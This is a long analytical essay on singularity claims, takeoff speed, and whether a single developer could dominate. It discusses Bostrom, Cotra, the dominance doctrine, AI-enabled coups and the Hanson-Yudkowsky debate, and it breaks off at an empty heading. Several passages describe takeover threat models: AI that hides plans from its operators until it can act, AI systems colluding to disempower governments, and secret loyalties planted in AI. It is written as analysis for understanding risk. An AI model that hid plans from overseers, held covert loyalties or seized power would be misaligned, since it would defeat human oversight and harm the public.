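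Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly said that the singularity is near or under way. In February 2025 he said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity" (quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In January 2026 he said that it had begun, and compared it to an event horizon because there was no way back (LaPresse, 2026). Later that month, he reacted to a social network where AI agents post messages to one another by writing "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

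In an interview that Longport reports, Musk said the singularity is called that because it is hard to know what will happen, but he also predicted fully automated self-improvement by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He has also forecast that AI and robots will increase economic output tenfold in ten years, according to a summary of *Elon Musk* (2026), a March episode of the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. That would require growth of about 26 per cent a year, above the 20 per cent that Nordhaus used to define a singularity. These forecasts are easier to check than most statements about the singularity, though Musk's record is poor. Electrek (2026) points out that he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026.

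Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. If progress is exponential, his term is more accurate than "the singularity", since an exponential never becomes infinite and has no special date. But his company's expectations are no more modest than those of leaders who use that word. Anthropic says its Claude models already help build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Such automation could begin an intelligence explosion.

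### Where they disagree

The four men largely agree about the state of AI in 2026. Altman's term "larval" and Hassabis's term "soft" both describe AI that speeds up research while people remain in charge of it. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Someone could accept all these facts and describe the situation as being in the singularity, on its eve or in its foothills.

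They disagree more about what comes next. Musk forecasts tenfold economic growth, while Altman thinks that gross domestic product may fall even as people become much better off, because AI will make so many things cheap. A decade of stagnant measured output would disprove Musk's forecast but not Altman's.

Altman and Amodei also differ over policy. One of Altman's interviewers described a new proposal by Amodei that companies should release their models to the public before training them further. Altman agreed with the aim but thought shared limits on self-improvement were more important. Such limits would be pointless if self-improvement were already beyond human control, so Altman must believe that people can still affect it, despite what he said about event horizons.

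Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Nearest meaning | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Progress follows a smooth exponential (Altman in 2025, Amodei) | Accelerating change | Steady doubling times on measures chosen in advance; a sudden jump or a plateau would count against it |
| We are past the event horizon (Altman in 2025) | Event horizon | Well-informed forecasts fail far more often than they used to, and attempts to stop the process fail |
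| We are in the singularity (Altman in July 2026) | Arrival of superintelligence | AI outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work |
| We are on the eve of it (Altman in December 2026) | Intelligence explosion | AI research keeps accelerating with little human direction, soon after the statement |
| We are in the foothills (Hassabis) | Economic singularity, loosely | AGI arrives by about 2030, followed by a century's worth of change within a decade |
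| Output will grow tenfold in ten years (Musk) | Economic singularity | The world economy doubles about every three years |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tries several such tests in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that, as far as he knows, none of these chief executives has defined the word. This overlooks Hassabis's explanation, although Marcus calls "foothills" the safer claim. He argues that people can still switch AI off, and that the merger of humans and AI that Kurzweil expects has not happened. By his count, AI could do at most two of ten things that a system as good as the best humans should be able to do.

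Marcus was writing in the summer of 2026. That September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. A correct solution is strong evidence of superhuman ability in one field, but Good's definition covers every intellectual activity. It is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, because a system can prove theorems without improving itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* makes this distinction and compares self-improving AI to a living cell. Chemists have made some of a cell's components but cannot yet make them sustain one another. Likewise, AI can improve parts of its own machinery under human direction without being able to keep the whole process going.

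### Nothing becomes infinite

Other critics object to the word itself. The computer scientist Ed Felten argues in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, that there is no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve at an infinite rate. Sandberg's examples of feedback showed that even growth faster than exponential would not guarantee an infinite rate.

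Felten also writes that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially over time. In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that human output did so for most of history. Population growth rose from about 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, so the doubling time fell from roughly 70,000 years to 70. Christiano agrees that growth rates cannot rise forever, which gives up the mathematical meaning of "singularity". He keeps the economic meaning by asking whether there is room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year, which he thinks most people would call a singularity.

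*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes a similar mathematical point and adds that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, on the usual Elo scale for chess, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to say both that its rating grows linearly and that its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year.

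This objection does not defeat every version of the singularity. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on the same date even when plotted on a logarithmic scale. People can also avoid much of the difficulty by measuring something meaningful in itself, such as economic output or the time a rival needs to catch up. Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

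### A dilemma for believers

Some critics want to abolish the word. They argue that "singularity" is either literal or metaphorical, and that believers are in trouble either way.

Taken literally, the singularity is an artefact of an equation. In a simple formula for water circling a drain, for example, speed is inversely proportional to distance from the centre, so it becomes infinite at the centre. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the formula must fail somewhere. By the same reasoning, a model in which AI becomes infinitely capable must leave something out.

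This is correct, but it only rules out reaching infinity. Water does speed up as it approaches the drain, and AI might improve enormously before the equation describing it stopped holding. Chalmers similarly says that a process that stopped at the limits of physics would be close enough to a singularity. The critics reply that he is then using the word as a metaphor and must defend the metaphor instead.

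If the word is metaphorical, they say, it stands for a radical transformation that believers predict from exponential trends. But the same data may fit an S-curve, which begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Early measurements can hardly distinguish the two, because the percentage by which an S-curve falls below its original exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is only 1 per cent lower, and at half the ceiling it is 50 per cent lower.

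The second half of the dilemma is a good argument against anyone who just extends a curve, as Kurzweil does. It is much weaker against the claim that the transformation will happen, because an S-curve shows that growth must end but not at what level. If the ceiling is far above human ability, AI will pass us long before it levels off. The argument also doesn't answer Good or Chalmers, who reason from what intelligent machines could do rather than from past trends. Hassabis's forecast also requires only human-level AI with very large effects. The critics themselves accept that superhuman machines could arrive even if everyone stopped using the word "singularity".

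### Narrower terms, and a defence of the loose one

Many writers on AI safety already do without the word "singularity". MIRI, where Yudkowsky distinguished the three schools, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Walsh suggests that one reason to avoid the word is its association with life extension and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, the interviewer introduces his conversation with the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as one about "recursive self improvement".

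Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, uses similarly specific terms, although he works at Google DeepMind, the laboratory Hassabis founded. He describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Someone using these terms can predict superintelligence without also predicting an intelligence explosion, which is hard to do with "singularity".

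Still, a loosely defined word can refer to something real. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began and whether it was sudden enough to be called a revolution, but the name is useful for grouping changes that happened together and reinforced one another. "Singularity" could do the same for faster research, machines that outperform people and an economy that no longer depends on human labour. Vinge never meant the word in its strict mathematical sense, so the fact that nothing becomes infinite is no objection to his use of it.

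Loose use of the word does more harm when an argument relies on it as a premise. Some critics suspect that talk of a singularity increases the speakers' own power, but none of the four leaders' statements implies that one developer would get far ahead of the rest. In the December conversation, Altman said that power should not become too concentrated in a single model, company or person, and that he imagined several leading AI companies coexisting. He could not consistently hope for that if a singularity meant, by definition, that one company would win.

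## The view that a sudden jump would give one group control

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the development of superintelligence might end in one of three ways, including victory by a single company. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) relays the account, first published in The Information. In one ending, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency polices every leading laboratory. In another, the laboratories pool their research in an international consortium. In the last, one developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power, and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman called this outcome terrible, but he reportedly also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

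Altman named this ending after Yudkowsky. Its best-known statement, though, is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a year before Altman and others founded OpenAI.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could dictate the future. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, divides his answer into two parts. A project might gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, and might then use it to form a "singleton".

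Bostrom took this second term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of the world it governs. The definition doesn't specify who runs the agency or how much it interferes in people's lives, so a world government with these powers would be a singleton whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship.

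An actor could have a decisive strategic advantage and never form a singleton. One reader of KatjaGrace's summary suggested that the United States was close to such an advantage in 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. That reader thought the destruction of a few cities might not have defeated it. In any case, the United States did not try to conquer the world.

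A takeoff is more likely to leave one project dominant if it is short compared with that project's lead over its rivals. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. If a takeoff lasted one week, the leader would finish long before a rival three months behind had started. If it lasted ten years, the same rival would be going through its own takeoff alongside the leader for all but the first three months.

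One project can become dominant even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. If progress accelerates during the takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Smooth trends could produce this acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the research effort of all the world's AI systems would be growing about 25-fold a year by the time it equalled that of human researchers. At that rate, AI's contribution could go from a twenty-fifth of the human total to 25 times the human total in two years.

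Bostrom lists speed as only one influence on the gap. The others are how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or seize its gains, how easily a project that is far ahead can stay there, and whether AI solves problems of loyalty. People who work on a secret project can quit, or leak or sell its methods, but AI workers that reliably followed instructions would not.

Bostrom also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton. One of his reasons is that it might accept risks that people might refuse. In an example from the reading group's discussion, the United States would probably have refused a gamble with an even chance of world domination or its own destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average result might accept it. This makes his argument stronger for an AI pursuing its own goals than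 for a company or government, whose members may be afraid, have scruples or disagree.

### From a lead in months to a lead in capability

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, applies the argument to the companies of 2026. She starts from the need for defence. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems can already find so many security holes in important software that developers depend on AI to find and patch them in time. Auditors may need AI to catch frauds that AI makes subtler and faster, and militaries may need it to hold off other militaries' AI. This defence works only if the defenders' AI is not much worse than the attackers'.

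When Cotra wrote in June 2026, the best systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. But she argues that once AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months' lead will mean a much larger gap in capability. She sees a good chance that a company with that lead around the time AI matches people at AI research would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. If no other system could then check that company's AI, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

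Hyperbolic growth shows how this could happen. Suppose the leader's capability is 1/(T − t), where t is the date in months and T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. A rival that follows the same path three months later has a capability of 1/(T − t + 3). Dividing the leader's capability by the rival's gives

1 + 3/(T − t).

The leader stays three months ahead of the rival throughout. With 12 months left before T, it is 1.25 times as capable as the rival. With three months left it is twice as capable, and with one month left it is four times as capable.

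On an exponential curve with growth rate g, by contrast, the ratio is e³ᵍ on every date. The table compares the two kinds of growth, with the exponential curve doubling every year, and also includes a rival nine months behind.

| Months before T | Hyperbolic growth, rival 3 months behind | Hyperbolic growth, rival 9 months behind | Exponential growth, rival 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.19 |
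| 12 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 1.19 |

Two years before T, the leader's advantage is smaller on the hyperbolic curve than on the exponential one. A small gap between companies today is not evidence for or against Cotra's argument, since her model also predicts a small gap until late in the process.

The gap can widen even if the acceleration doesn't continue towards infinity. Suppose each developer's capability doubles every year until its AI crosses some threshold, and every month after that. If the leader crosses the threshold three months before its rival, the leader's capability doubles three times in those months. The leader goes from having 1.19 times the rival's capability to having eight times, and the ratio then stays at eight because both are growing at the same rate again.

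If progress eventually reaches a ceiling, the rival gets there three months after the leader and the gap disappears. A lead that comes only from acceleration is therefore temporary. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use it while it lasted, for example to stop the rival's research by melting everyone else's chips.

### How large a lead would have to be

In a contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano argued against Bostrom that an AI four times as capable as its nearest rival might not be enough to control anyone. He said new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. The group normally sells or leases its technology, since a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold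 increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he considered conceivable but unlikely.

World output was then roughly 80 trillion dollars a year, so even a 10,000-fold increase would have made the team's billion dollars equivalent to only about an eighth of world output. A richer developer needs a smaller jump. A company that spends 100 billion dollars a year would reach the same share with a hundredfold increase. But if the rest of the world were using AI as good as the nearest rival's, the hyperbolic model would give a leader three months ahead a hundredfold advantage only about 22 hours before T, and the model is least believable so close to its infinity. It gives much stronger support for a large temporary advantage than for one company outproducing the world.

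Defenders of Bostrom's view can answer that control does not require outproducing the world. In the discussion under the post, one reader pointed out that it might be enough to overpower the armed forces of the main countries, which use only a small part of the world economy. A project could also steal what it could not produce. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal without serious consequences. But he allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 to 90 per cent. He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

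Christiano has since become much more worried about a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He worries that AI would seize power for itself. His forecast supports the early steps of the argument, about speed and capability, but doesn't imply that the company that built the AI would be in charge.

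### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra describes two ways a company with such a lead might gain power over a state. It could sell its AI to the government until the police and the military depended on it. If the company had trained the AI to follow its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, foreign double agents would in effect be running the government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons that threatened even the American military. She calls the second possibility plausible, depending on how fast the takeoff is.

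One response would be to keep several companies' AI equally capable at all times. But Cotra thinks that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe, and that such a precise balance would be hard to engineer. On the hyperbolic curve, with one month left, the leader could be no more than three days ahead if its AI were to stay within 10 per cent of its rival's.

She is more interested in two legal requirements:

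- Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

A third party would have to verify that companies complied with either rule.

The sales requirement would reduce the capability lead itself. Rivals could use the leader's best model in their own research, and governments could use it for defence. Amodei's proposal that companies release each model to the public before training it further would have a similar effect. But buyers would not get the leader's computing power, so they might run far fewer copies. Criminals and hostile states could also buy the model and misuse it, unless the seller can restrict dangerous uses without holding back what defenders need.

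Requiring the AI to obey the law would not reduce the leader's capability, but it would limit what its managers could do with it. This works only if whoever controls the law doesn't abuse that power. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, with the executive branch deciding which goals the AI should have. Law-abiding AI would be little protection against a government that could rewrite the law. It might still help if the AI also refused orders that broke constitutional limits, but someone would have to decide how the AI should interpret those limits.

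### The dominance doctrine

Many people who hold this view are thinking about competition between countries, especially the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reconstructs a "dominance doctrine" from their published statements, which holds that the first actor to develop superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The doctrine has three stages.

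On this view, once AI automates research, human experts no longer limit progress. Shortages of chips or energy might not limit it for long either, because AI could help design more efficient chips and speed up their production. The gap between the leader and everyone else then grows faster and faster, so rivals can't catch up even if the lead was small at first.

The paper calls this progress "exponentially compounding", but if all groups grow exponentially at the same rate, only the absolute gap between them widens. If a leader with a capability of 119 and a rival with 100 both double, they reach 238 and 200, and the leader is still 1.19 times as capable. The relative gap widens only if growth is faster than exponential or the leader grows faster than its rivals. The leader could grow faster if better AI brought it more money and chips. If its capability doubled every six months and a rival's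 doubled every twelve, the ratio of its capability to the rival's would double every year.

In the doctrine's second stage, the leader turns research into military strength. AI might produce new weapons, huge coordinated drone swarms, cyber-attacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. Automated factories could produce the hardware in enormous quantities.

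Finally, the leader uses its strength to keep its position. It could neutralise its opponents with little loss or risk to itself, and stop all other AI programmes by force or the threat of force. This would explain how a lead of a few months could last. But it also requires the leader to act in time, and a leader able to do this might decide not to or might wait too long.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for the doctrine in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He finds it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He expects militaries without superintelligence to become "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He recommends a deal rather than conquest. Once it was clear that the United States would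 win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted rules on safety and against the technology's spread. Amodei has described a similar hope, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

Neither outcome is guaranteed, and Aschenbrenner regards China as a formidable competitor. The doctrine's supporters therefore mostly use it to argue that their side must stay ahead. If both sides believe that coming second means permanent defeat, both have reason to take safety risks they would otherwise avoid.

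Supporters also appeal to history. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom the paper quotes, compare a nation that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. KatjaGrace's readers had argued over the same comparison in 2014. A few hundred Spaniards twice overthrew large empires, which suggests that it was more than luck. But they had many local allies, and the diseases they brought killed many of their opponents. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could likewise exploit divisions between human factions, perhaps by advising one of them. The example shows that a small force can defeat a much larger society without outproducing it, but it is weaker evidence that better technology alone would be enough.

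Some companies have made the same prediction about business. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic told investors it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This prediction was about outsiders catching up with a leading group, so Cotra's observation that three companies were within months of one another in June 2026 does not refute it. But her observation does show that no member of that group had yet pulled far ahead of the others.

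*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story based on similar assumptions about automated research. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. The story has two endings: the race continues in one and slows down in the other. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

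The story has a very fast takeoff, but the winner does not necessarily rule. In the race ending, as Cotra describes it, the AI systems of the United States and China cooperate to disempower both governments. The dominance doctrine depends on Good's proviso about docility, so someone who accepts the rest of it but doubts the proviso should expect the AI, rather than its owners, to end up in charge. A scenario can show that a set of assumptions is consistent, and may reveal a step that people had overlooked, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true.

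### Who inside the winning institution would rule

Even if a country or company gained a decisive advantage, its members might disagree about how to use it. KatjaGrace reports that Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group working on a project from the size of the group that controls it. She adds that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the atomic bomb in 1945, but that any small group involved would have found this hard. Building and using the bomb required scientists, aircrews, officers and a government, and many of these people could have refused to take part.

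She also points out that extremely capable AI would not necessarily give anyone a strategic advantage. All the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than humanity, but they would not act as one if different people controlled different copies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises a related doubt about whether a state that won an AI race could stay stable internally.

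In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a few people, or even one, might nevertheless gain control of such a state. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber-attacks. They think leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three things that would increase the risk.

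One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to the leader of an institution. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, so many people have some power to resist. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI would need far fewer supporters. The authors worry most about armed forces, which could adopt autonomous weapons hastily because of competition with other countries. AI in the civil service could also strengthen surveillance, censorship and propaganda. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might have little effect, because AI could do the participants' work.

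Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI system might appear to serve the law and the public while covertly serving one person or group. Since many AI systems can come from the same original model, a few compromised systems could affect an entire workforce. Government officials or foreign powers might try to create such loyalties, but the authors consider leaders within AI projects the greatest danger. The danger grows if those leaders have already replaced their employees with loyal AI, because fewer humans could notice.

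The last is exclusive access. A few senior people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use the most capable AI. They could then plan, persuade and develop technology better than anyone trying to stop them.

Exclusive access is most clearly connected to a sudden jump. If progress is slow and several developers have similar systems, other people can use comparable AI to investigate a plot or defend against it. If one developer's AI is suddenly many times better, only those who control it can use AI that capable. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties are dangerous even without a jump, since a government could buy AI from an ordinary supplier and have it put the leader's commands above the law. Hadshar makes a similar distinction in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a summary of her introduction to the subject for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.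 She describes automation as making human labour less valuable and giving small groups large AI workforces, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also give one developer a huge advantage in capability.

The report is mainly about seizing control of a country. The forum post that introduces it, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), suggests that similar dynamics could allow someone to take over the world, perhaps starting with the country that leads in superhuman AI. The post also compares a coup with an AI takeover. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself in a takeover or for a small group that controls it in a coup. Making AI more obedient to its operators would therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but not the risk of a coup, and might even increase the latter by giving plotters more reliable tools.

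Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several outside groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures resemble Cotra's, but using several suppliers also addresses her worry about depending on one company. That measure would work only while several companies had adequate AI, so it would be least useful after the kind of jump she fears.

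*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the most important parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It also argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. As long as nobody knows who will win, every competitor has some reason to accept an agreement that protects the losers, but a clear leader has much less reason to accept one.

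### Estimates of how likely this is

Forethought, the research organisation that published the coup report, also published probability estimates in its newsletter in November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), cited here by its author's forum username, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those controlling them intend.

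Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total risk. They are less likely mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

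The estimates combine the author's intuitive judgements with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive judgements. Such a model can keep a set of guesses consistent, but it adds no independent evidence. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. A route with four steps has a 13 per cent chance if each step is 60 per cent likely given the earlier ones, and a 41 per cent chance if each is 80 per cent likely. Few people could say with confidence which of these inputs is better for an event that has never happened, so the author gives wide ranges.

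The 23 per cent also applies only if both assumptions hold, so it is not the overall probability of such an outcome. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that both would hold would get about 14 per cent from those cases, and would have to estimate the rest separately. The figure is different, too, from the probability that a sudden jump would give one group control. It could include an autocracy overtaking the democracies over many years, for example. And if a sudden jump gave one country control of the world but several hundred people shared power in its government, that would not count, because the limit is 25 people.

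The comparison between routes is more useful than the total. If the author is generally too pessimistic or too optimistic, the estimates for most routes are probably off in the same direction, which affects the order of the routes less than the size of the estimates. The author also gives a reason for the comparison that other people can examine, which is that governments can see powerful companies and stop them.

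Bostrom's discussion of monitoring gives that reason some support. He expects large powers that foresee an intelligence explosion to watch the projects involved or take control of them, and he thinks very large projects may be easy to monitor. A company with enormous data centres would struggle to hide them. But he also warns that the authorities might fail to recognise the danger, for instance if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Officials cannot judge from the sight of a data centre how capable the AI inside has become during the past month.

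Cotra's scenario gives a stronger reason to doubt the low estimate for company leaders. In it, the police and armed forces already depend on the leading company's AI when the company's lead becomes overwhelming. The government would still have the legal authority to seize the company, but it might have to rely on the company's own AI to do so. If governments become that dependent before they establish independent checks, 8 per cent is probably too low. If they take control of the leading companies early, the risk from company leaders falls and more of the risk comes from the officials who replace them.

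## The view that the gains would be spread among many

Some people expect AI to transform the world but do not think one group would win. Hanson expected human-level machines to speed up growth enormously, but thought the gains would be spread across the whole economy. He defended this position against Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

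### The 2008 debate

The collection of Hanson and Yudkowsky's posts opens with Hanson asking readers to imagine that they are investors and that a company called UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that are good at improving each other. The company plans to keep the best tools secret, use them to build better ones, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what evidence would make this plan believable. The closest real example he knows of is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s invented tools such as the computer mouse and used them to develop the next ones. The inventions were excellent, but other companies adopted them and made most of the money.

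Hanson thought gains usually spread widely because progress consists mostly of small improvements that many people make in different places. Companies sell these improvements, employees take them to new jobs, and competitors copy what they see. A machine as capable as a person would also need an enormous stock of knowledge, which one team could hardly produce alone. He therefore expected AI developers to trade with one another and with everyone else, so that they would all grow faster together.

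Secrecy could still give a developer some advantage. Suppose one project does a tenth of the world's AI research, publishes nothing, and reads everything others publish. It can use all the new ideas while its rivals can use only nine-tenths of them, so it might progress about 11 per cent faster. That would help it commercially but would hardly give it control of the world. Now suppose the project's AI makes its own researchers ten times as productive and helps nobody else. The project then does slightly more than half of all AI research and has about 2.1 times as many new ideas to use as its rivals.

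Yudkowsky expected something like this second case, but much more extreme. Engelbart's tools helped engineers but didn't improve the brains that produced their ideas, whereas AI that redesigned AI would be improving the inventor. Yudkowsky also expected a few deep insights to matter more than many small ones. He doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily exchange parts, so rivals might find little to buy or copy. His favourite evidence was the human brain, which evolved from an ape's brain through fairly small changes. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological machinery as humans, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

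AI's development since then has partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single general approach to training now produces systems that can write, program and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's idea of a market in separately built skills. But these systems learn from text that millions of people wrote, so Hanson was right that the stock of knowledge matters. Several companies had also built comparable systems by mid-2026. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI in the 2010s had become more general, and sooner, than he had described to Hanson.

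The economist Bryan Caplan took Hanson's side on Econlib (2013). He thought that if superintelligence came at all, it would come gradually and in a decentralised way, with no dramatic advantage for whoever was first. He also doubted that it would come, and was surprised that Hanson found it plausible.

The weakest point in Hanson's case is the speed of copying. Suppose rivals always need two months to copy the leader's latest improvements. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.12 times as capable as theirs. If it doubles every month, the leader's is four times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 400 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly warns that small gaps in technical skill between model providers could lead to large gaps in capability and power. Hanson's conclusion holds only if copying speeds up along with research.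 That might happen if rivals used their own AI to work out what the leader had done, but the fact that ideas leak does not guarantee it.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano gave a different reason to doubt a surprise winner. Before anyone builds an AI that could overpower the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and others will build still weaker ones before that. People will want to use these weaker systems, so by the time an AI that could overpower the world arrives, the weaker systems will already have changed the economy, and the leader's competitors will be using them too.

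Suppose each year's AI makes its users twice as productive as the previous year's. After five years, a developer with the newest AI is 32 times as productive as someone without any, but only twice as productive as someone using last year's. A project that could easily defeat the world of 2018 might therefore have little chance against a world where others also use recent AI.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, compared with about 3 per cent in recent decades. Hyperbolic growth, in which output follows a curve that reaches infinity at a date T, also meets the definition. Output doubles between eight and four years before T, and first doubles within a single year between two years and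 one year before T. People would have the six years between the starts of these two doublings to prepare, although a leader's capability lead could still widen in that time.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a powerful system can have weaker predecessors that don't have a large effect. Shortly before physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, their pile could almost sustain one, but it hadn't changed the world. He also gave the example of an AI that could hide most of a plan from its operators, which would have reason to wait, while one that could hide the whole plan might act at once. The same could be true of people plotting to misuse AI, who need secrecy only until nobody can stop them.

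He also expected regulation and slow institutions to prevent weaker AI from transforming the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. World output might therefore look normal until very late. This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument, which requires weaker AI to be widely used, especially by the people who would have to resist the leader.

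In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper point out that progress without any sudden jump can still be extremely fast. They write that a laboratory with AI that can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Steady improvement could produce such an acceleration because most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. If AI does 90 per cent of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times faster. At 99 per cent, it goes 100 times faster.

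A workforce 100,000 times larger would not make research 100,000 times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need computers for their experiments. But if research speed grew only with the cube root of the workforce, it would still rise about 46-fold, and a laboratory could do almost four years of research in a month. Cotra and Piper's point stands unless a lack of computers would slow research much more than this estimate assumes. Christiano's argument makes it more likely that rivals would also be close to this stage, but this would help them only if they reached it before the leader used its temporary advantage.

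### Many minds and many owners

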